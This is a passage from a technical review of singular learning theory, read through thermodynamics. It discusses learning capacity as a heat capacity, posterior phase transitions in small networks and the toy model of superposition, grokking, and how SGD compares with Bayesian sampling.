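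The four formulas also quantify how n and β differ as inverse temperatures. Differentiating −log Z_n with respect to β gives the energy on the training data, with an average excess of λ/β − ν. Raising n by one also changes the disorder and gives the loss on a new data point, with an average excess of λ/n at β = 1. For the Gaussian mean, the thermal energy in units of the temperature is 0 by the first definition and ½ by the second.

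The two heat capacities are closer to each other than the two energies. Defined through n, the heat capacity is λ. Defined through β, it averages

λ + β² dν/dβ,

if one may differentiate the large-n formula. It equals λ at every temperature when ν is constant, as in regular models. In singular models it approaches λ at high temperature, in agreement with the Imai estimator.

### Sample size as inverse temperature

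LaMont and Wiggins start from the average energy U in their convention, the expected loss on new data, and define the learning capacity as

C = −n² dU/dn.

For a regular model, U exceeds the entropy of the true distribution by d/(2n), so C = d/2, the same heat capacity as a free particle in d dimensions. The Akaike information criterion, a standard tool for comparing models, relies on this universal contribution of 1/(2n) per parameter. LaMont and Wiggins say they were the first to connect it with equipartition.

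For the singular case, the 2017 paper takes the free energy from Watanabe's book instead of deriving it. Differentiating it gives a learning capacity of γ/2, where γ acts as an effective number of parameters. The paper calls γ the learning coefficient, but γ is 2λ in the notation used here, so a reader comparing values across papers can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

Their examples at finite n are more original. Physicists say that a degree of freedom freezes out when it stops contributing to the heat capacity, as vibrations do in a cold quantum system. LaMont and Wiggins found similar effects in learning. Suppose a Gaussian mean has a Gaussian prior that carries as much information as n₀ earlier measurements. The expected excess loss per parameter is then 1/(2(n + n₀)), and differentiating gives

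C = (d/2)/(1 + n₀/n)².

If n₀ = 100, the learning capacity is a quarter of d/2 at 100 measurements and 83% of d/2 at 1,000. This model is regular, so a low capacity at one sample size does not show that a model is singular, because the prior may still be determining the parameters.

The opposite freeze-out occurs when the mean can take only integer values. With a noise variance of 15, the posterior has a width of √(15/n), which equals the spacing between integers at n = 15. Equipartition holds when n is far below 15, because the posterior covers many integers. Once n is far above 15, the posterior concentrates on one integer and the heat capacity falls to zero. The volume law gives the same answer, because a single integer has positive prior probability, so V(ε) stops shrinking as ε approaches 0 and λ = 0.

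The capacity can also exceed d/2. If the data are uniform between 0 and an unknown endpoint, the loss rises linearly as the model's endpoint moves above the true one, so V(ε) is proportional to ε and the capacity of this one-parameter model tends to 1. The height of a gas molecule under gravity contributes T to its energy in the same way. The uniform model violates Watanabe's conditions, because an endpoint that is slightly too small makes some of the data impossible.

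LaMont and Wiggins used a singular model, a mixture of two substances that decay at different rates. Its three free parameters are the two rates and the share of one substance. With 100 observations and equal shares decaying at rates 1 and 10, the learning capacity was 1.5, as equipartition predicts. When the data came from a single substance with rate 1, the learning capacity was 0.61. They interpret this as about one effective parameter, since a substance with a share of zero has no measurable rate.

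The value of 0.61 is still below its asymptotic limit. Let a be the second share, b the difference between the rates and c the error in the first rate. Near the point where all three are zero, the loss behaves like (ab + c)² + a²b⁴. Watanabe resolves this same function and finds λ = 3/4, so the learning capacity should approach 0.75 under a bounded prior that covers this region. Parameters with nearly equal rates take up the largest part of the low-loss volume, but a hundred observations are apparently too few to show this.

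LaMont and Wiggins propose calling a model "sloppy" if its learning capacity is below d/2. The term comes from systems biology, where it describes models in which many combinations of parameters hardly affect the predictions. The usual definition relies on the spread of the Fisher matrix's eigenvalues, which can be changed at will by rescaling the parameters. They propose the capacity condition because it does not depend on the choice of parameters.

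### Learning capacity in trained networks

Chen and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks in 2023 and revised their paper in 2024. They used cross-validation to estimate U(n) as a test loss at about 15 sample sizes, up to 50,000 for images. At each size they drew four random subsets of the data and made five cross-validation splits of each subset. They trained five networks from different starting points on each split, which made 100 networks per sample size. They then fitted a smooth curve to U(n) and calculated C from its slope. In total they used about 35,000 networks and about 10,000 random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers.

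| Network | Task | Weights | Learning capacity | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Odd or even digits | 43,746 | 231 ± 204 | 0.04 |
| One hidden layer | Odd or even digits | 78,902 | 609 ± 560 | 0.09 |
| AllCNN | CIFAR-10 images | 262,238 | 4,571 ± 1,700 | 0.53 |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 images | 298,542 | 5,805 ± 1,145 | 0.43 |
| Recurrent network | WikiText-2 text | 13,480,817 | 5,777 ± 1,151 | 5.53 |
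| LSTM | WikiText-2 text | 13,962,014 | 14,762 ± 2,345 | 4.86 |

The heat capacities are all below 2% of the number of weights, and they also depend on the task. When the researchers made synthetic inputs effectively lower-dimensional, the heat capacity of one network of fixed size fell from about 1,100 to 70.

The individual numbers are much less certain than the trend. If the loss approaches its floor as C/n, a capacity of 231 at 50,000 samples corresponds to an excess loss of 0.005. The test loss is uncertain by about 0.01, which is why the error bar is almost as large as the estimate.

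Chen and colleagues recommend the capacity for choosing between models because models with a lower capacity tended to have a lower test loss. The rank correlation between the two was 0.40 for digits, 0.22 for CIFAR-10 and −0.03 for WikiText-2, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The failure on text is understandable, because almost all of the difference in test loss between the two text models must come from how well each could do with unlimited data, which the capacity does not measure. At the two million samples they used, the models' capacities correspond to excess losses of only 0.003 and 0.007, but their test losses differ by 0.67.

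They also argue that their procedure measures λ, but their two reasons do not hold up well for trained networks. First, they average the log loss of individual networks, which gives a Gibbs error. Even if training sampled from the posterior, the result would be λ + ν, or 2λ in a regular model. Second, the procedure assumes that the loss falls as 1/n. If it falls as n^(−α) with α below 1, C grows as n^(1−α) without limit. The capacity was still rising at the largest sample sizes for AllCNN and the LSTM.

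A variant that needed less compute replaced most of the training runs with Langevin sampling, adding data as the sampler ran. It gave much larger capacities, but they were still a small fraction of the number of weights. The experiments therefore support the qualitative claim that data constrain far fewer directions than a network has weights. The sampling estimator at a fixed n is a better way to get a value of λ, because it needs only one trained network and does not require differentiating a noisy learning curve.

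### Plummer's specific heat

The name "singular fluctuation" suggests to a physicist that ν is a heat capacity, since both involve variances of the log-likelihood. Plummer (2025), in *Thermodynamic Characterizations of Singular Bayesian Models*, revised in March 2026, presents this identification as exact.

The proof has two errors. The second derivative of −log Z with respect to β is minus the variance of the total log-likelihood, but Plummer gives it a positive sign, which is easy to fix. More seriously, he replaces the variance of the total with the sum of the variances of its terms. This is invalid because the log-likelihoods of different data points all depend on the same parameters, so they do not vary independently across the posterior.

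The Gaussian mean with a flat prior shows the difference. Let w = x̄ + δ, where x̄ is the sample mean and δ has posterior variance 1/n. The log-likelihood of point i changes by (X_i − x̄)δ − ½δ². This change has posterior variance (X_i − x̄)²/n + 1/(2n²), and the sum of these variances over the data tends to 1. In the log-likelihood of the whole dataset, the terms linear in δ cancel because the deviations from the sample mean sum to zero. Only −½nδ² remains, and its variance is ½. The covariances between the log-likelihoods of different points account for the difference of −½.

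Plummer also includes a factor of ½ in his definition of ν, which hides the error in this example because half the sum of variances and the heat capacity are both ½. The two also agree in any regular model that contains the true distribution, because λ = ν there. They differ when the data have variance 4 and the model assumes variance 1. The heat capacity is still ½, since the energy has the same shape as before, but ν is 2.

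ν and the heat capacity can also differ when the model is correct. For example, if the true mean is 0 and the model allows only means of zero or more, the optimum lies on the boundary and λ = ½. Numerical integration then gives ν ≈ 0.20 and an average heat capacity of 0.51 at β = 1, more than twice ν. The heat capacity is close to λ, which is consistent with the formula λ + β² dν/dβ when ν changes slowly with temperature.

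An appendix to the paper also estimates ν incorrectly, as half the variance of the total energy at β = 1. For a regular model that contains the truth, this gives d/4, half the correct value. The variance of the total is the right quantity for computing a heat capacity, but ν has to be computed from the sum of the variances of individual data points, as Hayashi and colleagues do.

Plummer's experiments do not resolve this question. One of them fits a reduced-rank regression with eight inputs, six outputs and 200 data points, sampling at seven values of β from 0.25 to 2. As β rises, his estimate of ν falls together with the posterior variance of the size and effective rank of the fitted matrix. The true and fitted ranks are both 2, so the optimal parameters form a smooth set without crossings. Matrices of this size and rank vary in 24 independent directions, and the unknown noise level adds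 one more. For large n, λ and ν are therefore both half of 25, or 12.5, so the experiment cannot distinguish them.

In the other experiment, which uses a mixture of two Gaussians, the estimate ν̂ of ν falls together with the variance of the share of data assigned to one component. This is weak evidence too, because V_n and the variance of any smooth quantity both fall roughly as 1/β when the posterior is nearly Gaussian. The paper's check of the gap between training and test loss is more useful. Averaged over independent datasets, the gap agreed with 2ν̂/n within sampling error. This relation follows from the four error formulas and does not depend on calling ν a specific heat.

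*Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* (Plummer, 2026) corrects the sign and lists the heat capacity separately from the WAIC sum V_n. But it still describes ν as the curvature of the free energy, so the same counterexamples apply. It also gives λ log n the wrong sign in the expansion of log Z.

The sounder part of this paper is a general identity. For any observable f that does not itself depend on β,

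d⟨f⟩/dβ = Cov(f, log-likelihood of the data).

An observable can therefore change quickly with temperature only if it, or the total energy, fluctuates strongly. The identity holds without any assumption about singularities or a large-n limit. Plummer uses it to study a Gaussian mixture, a reduced-rank regression and a network with ten hidden units over a wide range of temperatures. In each case he tracks a measure of structure, such as the number of active hidden units, together with β times its variance. This product peaks at an intermediate temperature. It would be constant if the posterior were nearly Gaussian, so the peak shows a departure from equipartition, which a fall in V_n would not.

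Plummer argues that observables should depend only on a model's predictions, but the observable he uses for the network, a count of active units, does not. Splitting one hidden unit into two identical halves leaves every prediction unchanged but raises the count from one to two. He calls the experiments illustrative and notes that sampling at many temperatures takes a lot of computation for large models.

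Peaks also limit the use of heat capacity as a count of effective parameters. The Gamma distribution describes fluctuations around a single set of optimal parameters. If the posterior is divided equally between two regions whose total energies differ by 20, movement between them adds ¼ × 20² = 100 to the heat capacity at β = 1, even if λ is only 5 in each region.

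## Phase transitions in the posterior, from 2021

Two regions of parameter space can share the posterior only while their free energies are nearly equal. To leading order, Watanabe's expansion gives a region with lowest loss L and learning coefficient λ a free energy of

nL + λ log n.

The first term grows in proportion to n and the second much more slowly. With few data points, a region with a high loss and a small λ can hold nearly all of the posterior. With more data, the posterior moves to a region that is more accurate but more complex, meaning it has a larger λ.

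Suppose the complex region has a loss that is lower by 0.01 and a λ that is higher by 5. With 1,000 data points, its better fit lowers its free energy by 10, but its complexity raises it by 34.5. The odds against it are about e²⁴ to 1. With 10,000 data points the two numbers are 100 and 46, and the odds are about e⁵⁴ to 1 in its favour. The free energies are equal when

0.01n = 5 log n,

at about n = 4,170.

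Dividing the free energy by n gives L + λ(log n)/n, which has the form of an energy minus a temperature times an entropy. The temperature is (log n)/n and the entropy is −λ. If each region is plotted as a point, with λ on the horizontal axis and L on the vertical, the region with the lowest free energy is the first one touched by a line of slope −(log n)/n moved up from below. As n grows, the line flattens and touches points further to the right. It never touches points above the lower edge of the convex hull, so those regions do not dominate at any n. Metallurgists use a similar tangent construction to find the stable phases of an alloy.

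The terms this formula omits can move the crossing. If the complex region's bounded remainder is higher by 3, the crossing moves from 4,170 to about 4,510. Noise in the data can move it further. If the complex region contains the truth and the outputs have Gaussian noise of variance 1, the difference in total loss between the two regions' best parameters has a variance of about 0.02n, so its standard deviation is about 9 at the crossing. Near the crossing, each extra data point changes the free-energy difference by only 0.0088 on average, so the crossing can easily come a thousand data points earlier or later in one dataset than in another.

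### Carroll's definitions and experiments

Carroll's master's thesis of October 2021, supervised by Murfet, studied phase transitions in small neural networks. Carroll summarises it in *Singular Learning Theory (SLT)*, a page about his research. His 2023 series of posts, *Distilling Singular Learning Theory*, presented the thesis's main ideas to a wider audience.

The definitions follow Herbert Callen's textbook on thermodynamics. A phase is a region that minimises the free energy and continues to do so when a control parameter changes slightly. In learning, the region is usually a neighbourhood of a singularity. The control parameter can be n or a feature of the model, the prior or the true distribution. At a first-order transition, the global minimum moves from one region to another, as it moves from liquid water to steam at the boiling point. A second-order transition can occur when two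 singularities merge.

Carroll illustrates merging with a loss that has one parameter w and a control parameter θ:

K = (w + s)²(w − s)⁴, where s = 1 − θ.

For s > 0 the loss K has two minima, at w = −s and w = s, and is zero at both. It is quadratic near w = −s, where λ = 1/2, and quartic near w = s, where λ = 1/4. At s = 0 the minima merge, giving K = w⁶ and λ = 1/6.

A physicist can work out what happens on the way. Measuring both w and s in units of n^(−1/6) removes n from the exponent, so the free energy without noise is

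F = (1/6) log n + g(n^(1/6) s),

where g is a smooth function. For large s the function g grows as half the logarithm of its argument, which adds (1/12) log n and restores the coefficient 1/4. With a million data points n^(1/6) is 10, so the two minima begin to act as one when s falls to about 0.1. Physicists call this finite-size scaling. The coefficient of log n changes abruptly from 1/4 to 1/6 only in the limit of infinite n.

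The thesis experiments used networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Carroll varied the true function instead of n. For each true function, Carroll ran four trials of 20,000 posterior samples each, with a standard Gaussian prior on the weights, and looked at where the samples lay.

In one experiment, both the model and the true network had two hidden units. The true units' weight vectors rotated towards each other as θ increased from 0 to π/2, where they coincided and a single unit with twice the output could replace them. The posterior moved to the one-unit region at about θ = 1.26, when the true vectors were still about 36 degrees apart and one unit could not reproduce the function exactly. When the vectors coincided, almost no samples used both units, although two units could still represent the function just as accurately. This fits the free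 energy formula, which allows a simpler region to dominate the posterior before it can reproduce the true function exactly.

The other experiment used three hidden units whose true weight vectors could add up to zero. When they do, reversing all three vectors and adjusting the other parameters leaves the function unchanged, so the perfect solutions form two separate regions. Scaling one of the true vectors away from this balance makes the reversed solution inaccurate, and Carroll found no posterior samples there. Even at the balance point, the posterior never favoured the region in which the active units cancel one another. Carroll suspected that the two regions have the same λ and differ only in lower-order terms.

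Carroll describes these results as a first-order and a second-order transition. The second label is less convincing to a physicist, because the dominant region stays dominant throughout the experiment and the other region loses its share when it stops fitting the data. Neither the average loss nor any other property of the dominant region has to behave unusually.

Carroll acknowledges that the loss of a ReLU network is not an analytic function of the weights, so λ is not well defined. He instead used a bound by Watanabe in which the complexity depends on the number of parameters in the smallest network that can represent the function. That number is five for one unit and nine for two. This count overstates the complexity because it ignores the freedom to rescale each unit's weights. The Gaussian prior, centred on zero, may also have favoured the one-unit region. The result held with a wider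 prior, but the sampler often became unstable. The experiments show that the posterior moves, but Carroll did not measure any free energies.

### Pentagons and hexagons

A quantitative test came two years later. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, compared the formula with sampled posteriors. (They are a different group from the Chen and colleagues who measured learning capacities.) Their network compresses six numbers into two and then tries to reconstruct them:

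output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

The matrix W has two rows and six columns, and b contains six biases. In every example only one of the six inputs is nonzero, and its value is random between 0 and 1. Each column of W represents one input as an arrow in the plane. Six arrows in a plane cannot all be perpendicular to one another, so they overlap. Storing more features than there are dimensions in this way is called superposition.

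Chen and colleagues proved that certain regular polygons are critical points of the loss. In the pentagon, five arrows point to the corners and the network ignores the sixth input, while in the hexagon it represents all six inputs.

| Arrangement | λ | Loss | Constant from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.06874 | 3.62 |
| Pentagon with a positive sixth bias | 8.5 | 0.06180 | 3.63 |
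| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.04819 | 6.38 |

One can find these values of λ by counting the stiff directions and dividing by two. The network has 12 weights and 6 biases. Rotating the hexagon does not change the loss, so 17 of the 18 directions are stiff and λ = 17/2. In the pentagon, the two components of the unused arrow and its negative bias can also vary without changing the loss, which leaves 14 stiff directions and λ = 7. Chen and colleagues note that Balasubramanian's kind of expansion is sufficient for such points. A physicist can therefore derive their main prediction without algebraic geometry. Some arrangements with four corners are harder. The loss there is not analytic, and the sampling estimator sometimes gave negative values for the most degenerate ones.

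The constants in the table are half the squared length of the parameter vector. They arise because the standard Gaussian prior assigns a lower density to the longer arrows of the hexagon. With this term included, the pentagon and hexagon have equal free energy when

0.02055n = 1.5 log n + 2.75,

which gives n = 601. Without the constant the answer would be about 445, so a term that is often dropped moves the crossing by a third. The pentagon with a positive bias has the same λ as the hexagon and a higher loss. It lies above the hull, so the leading terms never allow it to dominate.

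To test the prediction, the researchers sampled the posterior at a range of values of n, using ten random datasets at each. Every run used six chains and kept 3,000 samples in total. A program classified each sample by counting the corners of the polygon and the positive biases. The researchers then checked clusters of samples by eye, because a sample with five corners need not be close to the regular pentagon. The hexagon overtook the pentagon between 600 and 700 data points. Below about 400 data points, the classification became unreliable and there was less reason to expect the formula to hold.

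The agreement is impressive but depends on a factor of two. The paper's probability model contains half the squared error, while the table lists the full squared error. If the sampler used the model as printed, the loss gap should be 0.0103, and the same equation gives a crossing near n = 1,320. The calculation omits constants from the curvature of the loss and the size of the flat directions, which could account for the difference. Lowering the constant by about 6 would move the crossing back to n = 650. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the posterior moves from pentagon to hexagon than that the formula can predict the value of n at which it does.

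Chen and colleagues also show that if the constants are equal, each transition from one dominant region to the next must lower the loss by less per unit of λ than the one before, which is the convex hull condition again. They then compared these regions with plateaus in the training loss, but the pentagon-to-hexagon transition did not appear in their training runs.

### Grokking as a choice between basins

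In grokking, a network fits its training data early, performs badly on new data for a long time, and then improves sharply. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* proposes that the network moves from a memorising region with a large λ to a generalising region with a smaller λ, while the training loss stays close to zero.

In the transition between pentagon and hexagon, λ rises while the loss falls. If two regions instead have the same training loss, the leading terms of the free energy favour the one with the smaller λ at every n. The memorising network would then resemble a supercooled liquid, out of equilibrium from the start, and its delay in generalising would come from the training dynamics.

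The study analyses addition modulo a prime p, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock. Its networks have two layers, k hidden units and a squaring activation. For memorisation, it assumes that the hidden weights stay at their random initial values and only the output weights learn. With k between 2p − 1 and p², this gives

½p(2p − 1) ≤ λ ≤ ½pk.

For a generalising network that uses all its hidden units in distinct ways, it derives

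λ = ½k(3p − 1).

The main experiments use p = 53 and k = 1,024. For these settings, the formulas give between 2,783 and 27,136 for memorisation and 80,896 for generalisation. Memorisation therefore has the lower value, which is the reverse of what the explanation requires. According to the study, a trained network may use fewer distinct units, which would lower the generalisation value. The network would have to use at most 343 of the 1,024 units for that value to fall below the upper limit for memorisation.

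Two further problems make the comparison unreliable. The memorisation formula assumes that the hidden weights are fixed. Allowing them to move can only add stiff directions, so the formula may be far too low for the full network. The generalisation formula is too high at this width. The network has 53² = 2,809 possible input pairs and 53 outputs for each, or 148,877 numbers to predict. In a smooth valley the loss cannot have more stiff directions than that, so λ can be at most half that number, about 74,439. The formula exceeds this limit because it treats the inputs as arbitrary vectors, and pairs of integers constrain the weights less.

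The measurements are more favourable to the idea. Averaged over 100 training runs, λ̂, estimated from the training data alone, rose to a peak and then fell while accuracy on new data improved. Over the same period, λ̂ closely followed the trace of the matrix of second derivatives, a conventional measure of curvature. After the network had generalised, λ̂ kept falling to a plateau while the trace began to rise, so the estimator was measuring something that average curvature did not capture.

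But the measured values cannot confirm the formulas. When the researchers changed the sampler's step size or the strength of the spring that holds it near the trained network, the estimates changed by orders of magnitude. They therefore kept these settings fixed and tested only whether the final λ̂ grows linearly with p and with k. It did, but the network has 3pk weights, so an estimate proportional to the number of weights would also grow linearly with both. The researchers also concluded from the growth with k that a wide network is more than a small solution plus redundant units. The proposed ordering could still hold if the number of distinct units grows with k but stays below about k/3.

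The observed fall in λ̂ during grokking thus still needs a theoretical explanation. The study's claims cover only which region is statistically favoured, not the timing, which depends on the dynamics of training.

### Which physical expectations carry over

A physicist may object that none of these is a phase transition, because the free energy is smooth, as it is for a finite magnet. The objection is correct. For two regions with free energies F₁ and F₂, the exact total is

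F = −log(exp(−F₁) + exp(−F₂)),

which is smooth wherever F₁ and F₂ are. The kink appears only when one replaces this expression by the smaller of the two. The error is never more than log 2 ≈ 0.69, which is small beside the two terms of about 42 that balance in the first example.

Even with finitely many parameters, the free energy per data point can have a true kink as the true distribution varies, in the limit where n goes to infinity. In this limit, it equals the lowest loss in the model. The kink occurs where two regions exchange places as the lowest, if their losses cross at different slopes. Since n acts as an inverse temperature, this is a transition at zero temperature. Such level crossings also occur in finite physical systems, where two ground states exchange places as a field changes.

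Latent heat carries over well. In the first example, moving to the complex region at the crossing lowers the total loss by 41.7. The complex region also has more thermal energy, because at β = 1 a region's thermal energy is λ if one ignores noise, and this adds 5. The latent heat is therefore 36.7, or

Δλ(log n − 1),

where Δλ is the difference between the two learning coefficients. At the crossing, movement between the regions adds a quarter of its square, about 340, to the heat capacity.

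The latent heat also determines how gradual the transition is. The odds go from 10 to 1 for the simple region to 10 to 1 against it as n rises by a fraction of about 4.6/36.7, or 13 per cent, which is about 520 data points. For the pentagon and hexagon, the published constants imply that the same change happens as n rises from about 470 to 730. Such a transition sharpens very slowly as the crossing moves to larger n. Halving the relative width in the first example, with the same Δλ, would require a loss gap small enough to put the crossing at about six million data points. A magnet's transition sharpens in proportion to its number of spins, and learning transitions can do the same if Δλ grows with the size of the model.

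The analogy with phase coexistence is only partial. At the crossing, about half of the posterior samples come from each region, just as a small system at its boiling point spends part of its time in each phase. But a single network sampled from the posterior has one set of weights, so it is in one region or the other, whereas a glass of ice water contains both phases at once, with a surface between them. The posterior therefore has no equivalent of surface tension or of a droplet of the new phase.

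Phase transitions in the posterior do not require some of the features that physicists associate with continuous transitions. The weights of a general network have no positions in space, so there may be no correlation length that could diverge. Symmetry does not have to break either. The transition between the hexagon, which uses all six inputs equally, and the pentagon, which ignores one, occurs because their free energies cross. The full posterior remains symmetric because it contains all six choices of the ignored input with equal average weight.

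Universality still holds in a weaker form. The values of λ and m depend only on the local shape of the loss, so very different models can share them. In the merging example, every pair of quadratic and quartic minima that merges in the same way has the same exponent, 1/6, and the same function g after rescaling. These are classes of singularities, though, so a physicist should not expect them to match the universality classes of magnets or fluids. Critical exponents also appear in solvable models of grokking, which *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* cites along with a study that treats grokking as a first-order transition in two-layer networks.

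The word "transition" is still worth keeping for exchanges between regions. They involve the same competition between energy and entropy as a first-order transition, and the word suggests useful measurements, such as the latent heat or a peak in the heat capacity. A bend in a training curve is not enough to justify the word. A researcher should identify two regions and show that the posterior moves from one to the other, as Chen and Lau's group did.

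In 2024 Murfet told Filan that physicists can think of λ as something like a derivative of the free energy, which should change abruptly at a transition. A sudden change in the measured λ̂ would therefore be evidence that the posterior has moved. He also warned that the unknown lower-order terms could prevent a predicted transition, even in a toy model, and that nobody knew whether such transitions matter in very large networks. He suspected that most transitions would affect only some weights or some kinds of data, so a large network might go through many small ones while its total loss falls smoothly.

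## Equilibrium, training dynamics and finite data, from 2022

The transitions described so far happen in a posterior, which is an equilibrium distribution. Engineers, however, train networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each step of SGD computes the loss on a small random batch of examples and moves the weights slightly downhill, and training stops after a limited number of steps. This process is not guaranteed to reach equilibrium. A separate difficulty is that the learning coefficient describes the limit of infinite n around an exact minimum, and no real network meets both conditions.

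### Gradient noise and thermal noise

A sampler for the tempered posterior imitates a particle in a heat bath. Let U = nβL_n − log φ. One step of Langevin dynamics is

w → w − η∇U(w) + √(2η) × (standard Gaussian noise).

Levine gives the continuous-time result that the stationary density is proportional to exp(−U), which is the tempered posterior. This requires noise that is equally strong at every w and in every direction, and a run long enough to visit every region that matters.

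In SGD the noise comes from the choice of batch. Suppose the loss near a minimum is quadratic, with curvature h along some axis, and the gradients of single examples vary along that axis with variance s². With learning rate η and batches of B examples, the weights end up fluctuating along the axis with variance of about ηs²/(2Bh). The average excess loss from this motion is ηs²/(4B). Equipartition would make it T/2, so the axis has an effective temperature of

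T = ηs²/(2B).

Axes have the same temperature only if they have the same s². In a regular model that contains the true distribution, s² equals h at the minimum, because both equal the Fisher information. Stiff directions are therefore hotter, and the weights fluctuate with the same variance, η/(2B), in every direction. With curvatures of 1 and 0.01, a Gibbs distribution spreads ten times as far along the soft axis as along the stiff one, whereas SGD spreads equally far along both. The total excess loss is T/2 times the number of stiff directions under a Gibbs distribution, but η/(4B) times the sum of the curvatures under SGD, so measuring λ requires a separate sampler.

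The two-weight network y = abx shows what happens along a valley. Let g be the batch average of the prediction error times the input. An SGD step adds ηgb to a and ηga to b, so that

a² − b² → (1 − η²g²)(a² − b²).

With very small steps, a² − b² hardly changes, so the starting point determines where on the hyperbola ab = c the network ends up. With noisy data, g keeps fluctuating after the network reaches the hyperbola, so SGD drifts slowly towards the points where a and b are equal in size, which are the flattest on the curve. If the network can fit every example exactly, g becomes zero and the drift stops. A Gibbs distribution with a flat prior instead gives equal weight to every tenfold range of the ratio a/b, up to the limits set by the prior.

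Outside such simple cases, SGD may not have an equilibrium. *Machine learning in and out of equilibrium* reports that conventional SGD settles into a stationary state in which probability keeps circulating through the space of weights. The shape of this state depends on details such as whether batches are drawn with replacement. The paper also proposes a "thermalized" form of SGD for sampling the posterior after ordinary training.

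Other evidence suggests that SGD and Bayesian sampling give similar end results. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (2021), Skalse, Louis and colleagues estimated how often SGD converges on a given function that fits the training data, and found that this correlated well with the function's Bayesian probability across a range of architectures and datasets. Agreement on functions does not guarantee agreement on weights, since in the two-weight network SGD and the Gibbs distribution select the same function but put the weights in different places. Hennick and De Baerdemacker address the weights in *Almost Bayesian* (2026), where they model long SGD runs as diffusion through a porous medium. For reasonable settings, they find that the local steady state, if one exists, is effectively a tempered posterior adjusted for which nearby weights SGD can reach.

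### Where ergodicity matters

In *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* (2023), Jesse Hoogland, who later co-wrote the proposal for developmental interpretability, called the gap between Bayesian inference and SGD his biggest source of doubt. He compared the gap to the ergodic hypothesis in a reply to a reader. Physicists replace averages over time with averages over all states, assuming that a system eventually visits its states in proportion to their equilibrium weights. Singular learning theory similarly averages over all parameters, but nobody had made the corresponding argument for training, and SGD is not ergodic. Hoogland expected the formulas for SGD to differ from Watanabe's but still involve singularities.

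Some uses of the theory don't need this argument. When a researcher estimates λ̂, SGD only supplies the starting point, so only the sampler has to equilibrate, and only locally. The training run itself matters when someone uses free energies to predict which solution SGD will find, or when it will find it. In September 2026 Levine described which solution SGD will find as a central open question.

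Levine suggests starting with deep linear networks, whose training dynamics can be solved exactly. From suitable small initial weights, such a network learns one component of its target at a time, and the loss falls in steps. Between steps, the network stays near a saddle point for a while. The usual definition of λ fails there because some directions lower the loss, so the volume of parameters whose loss is at most ε above the saddle's does not shrink to zero with ε. One candidate replacement is the exponent for the volume of parameters whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below. Levine asks whether the right quantity rises at each step as the loss falls.

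The two-weight network rules out this candidate. If c is not zero, the origin is a saddle, and the loss near it changes by about −cab. The volume then shrinks as ε log(1/ε), with exponent 1, compared with ½ at the minimum. In larger networks, a surface of equal loss runs through every such saddle, so the exponent there is at most 1, however many weights the network has.

Hoogland expected most of the theory to carry over to networks whose training stops before they reach the minimum, with the singularities of the current loss level replacing those at the minimum. *Initial Quick Thoughts on Singular Learning Theory* (2025) suggests that early stopping may even help, because many functions have the same loss partway through training. This creates "pseudo-singularities" and lowers the effective number of parameters. The post adds that modelling these dynamics in realistic networks looks very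 hard.

### A test of the Arrhenius law

In chemistry, the Arrhenius law states that the rate at which a system escapes an unfavourable state is proportional to exp(−E/T), where E is the height of the barrier and T is the temperature. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested a similar law for training, replacing the barrier with the free-energy difference between the start and end states. He hypothesised that the waiting time before the transition grows exponentially with the drop in free energy.

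He trained 500 small networks to add modulo 53, each on a random 40% of the 2,809 possible pairs. For each of the 168 that grokked, he estimated λ before and after, calculated the change in free energy, and compared it with the logarithm of the time between memorising and generalising. The fitted line sloped downward, which he considers consistent with the hypothesis, but the free-energy difference explained little of the variation. The sign is also confusing, because his printed formula defines the difference as initial minus final free energy and predicts an upward slope. A downward slope matches his description in words only if the difference is final minus initial.

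Lakkapragada's second experiment trained 60 copies of the toy model of superposition for 4,500 steps each. He smoothed each loss curve and counted a transition wherever the loss fell by at least 10% of its total decrease. This time the line sloped upward. It sloped downward again under a cruder detection method without smoothing, and he called the experiment inconclusive.

A physicist would not expect the hypothesis to hold, because the rate of a transition depends on the barrier between the two states. Suppose state A has free energy 0, state B has −5, and the lowest pass between them is at 10, all in units of the temperature. The rate from A to B is then proportional to e⁻¹⁰ and the reverse rate to e⁻¹⁵. Lowering B to −20 leaves the rate from A to B unchanged, because the free energy difference between A and B fixes only the ratio of the two rates. Diamond lasts at room temperature because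 the barrier is high, even though graphite has a lower free energy. Among similar chemical reactions, a larger drop in energy often goes with a lower barrier, but that would shorten the waiting time, contrary to the hypothesis.

The data would be hard to interpret even if the barrier were known. The fit leaves out the 332 networks that never grokked, which may include those with the longest waiting times. Escape over a barrier is also random. If waiting times follow an exponential distribution, their natural logarithms have a standard deviation of 1.28 even when every run faces the same barrier. Chemists average over many escapes at each of several temperatures, plot the logarithm of the rate against 1/T, and calculate the barrier from the slope. The ratio of learning rate to batch size could serve as a rough temperature for SGD. Lakkapragada names a method for estimating the barrier as the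 next step.

### Degeneracy without a singularity

Another of Lakkapragada's experiments is relevant to the limit of infinite data. He fitted polynomials of degree up to 1,000 to 500 data points, with inputs confined to an interval such as [−0.5, 0.5]. A polynomial is a regular model, so λ should be half the number of coefficients. The estimates of λ were lower than that, especially on narrow intervals. He suggests this is because different polynomials coincide on a short interval, but two polynomials that agree on any interval are identical.

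A better explanation is that high powers of the inputs are tiny. If the inputs are spread evenly over [−0.5, 0.5], changing the coefficient of x¹⁰ by 1 adds only about 0.00002 to the total squared error over 500 points. The sampler treats such a direction as flat. Polynomials of the highest degrees also have more coefficients than there are data points, so the data leave some directions completely unconstrained. The low estimates can therefore be explained without a singularity in the population loss.

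Dmitry Vaintrob, an AI safety researcher, makes a similar argument about neural networks in *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*. He accepts that free energy controls Bayesian generalization and that λ̂ is worth measuring. He denies that λ̂ mainly reflects a singularity, except in very small models of perhaps 20 parameters and in some highly symmetric ones. His example is a network with 128 hidden units and a true output of zero:

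f(x) = a₁ tanh(b₁x) + … + a₁₂₈ tanh(b₁₂₈x).

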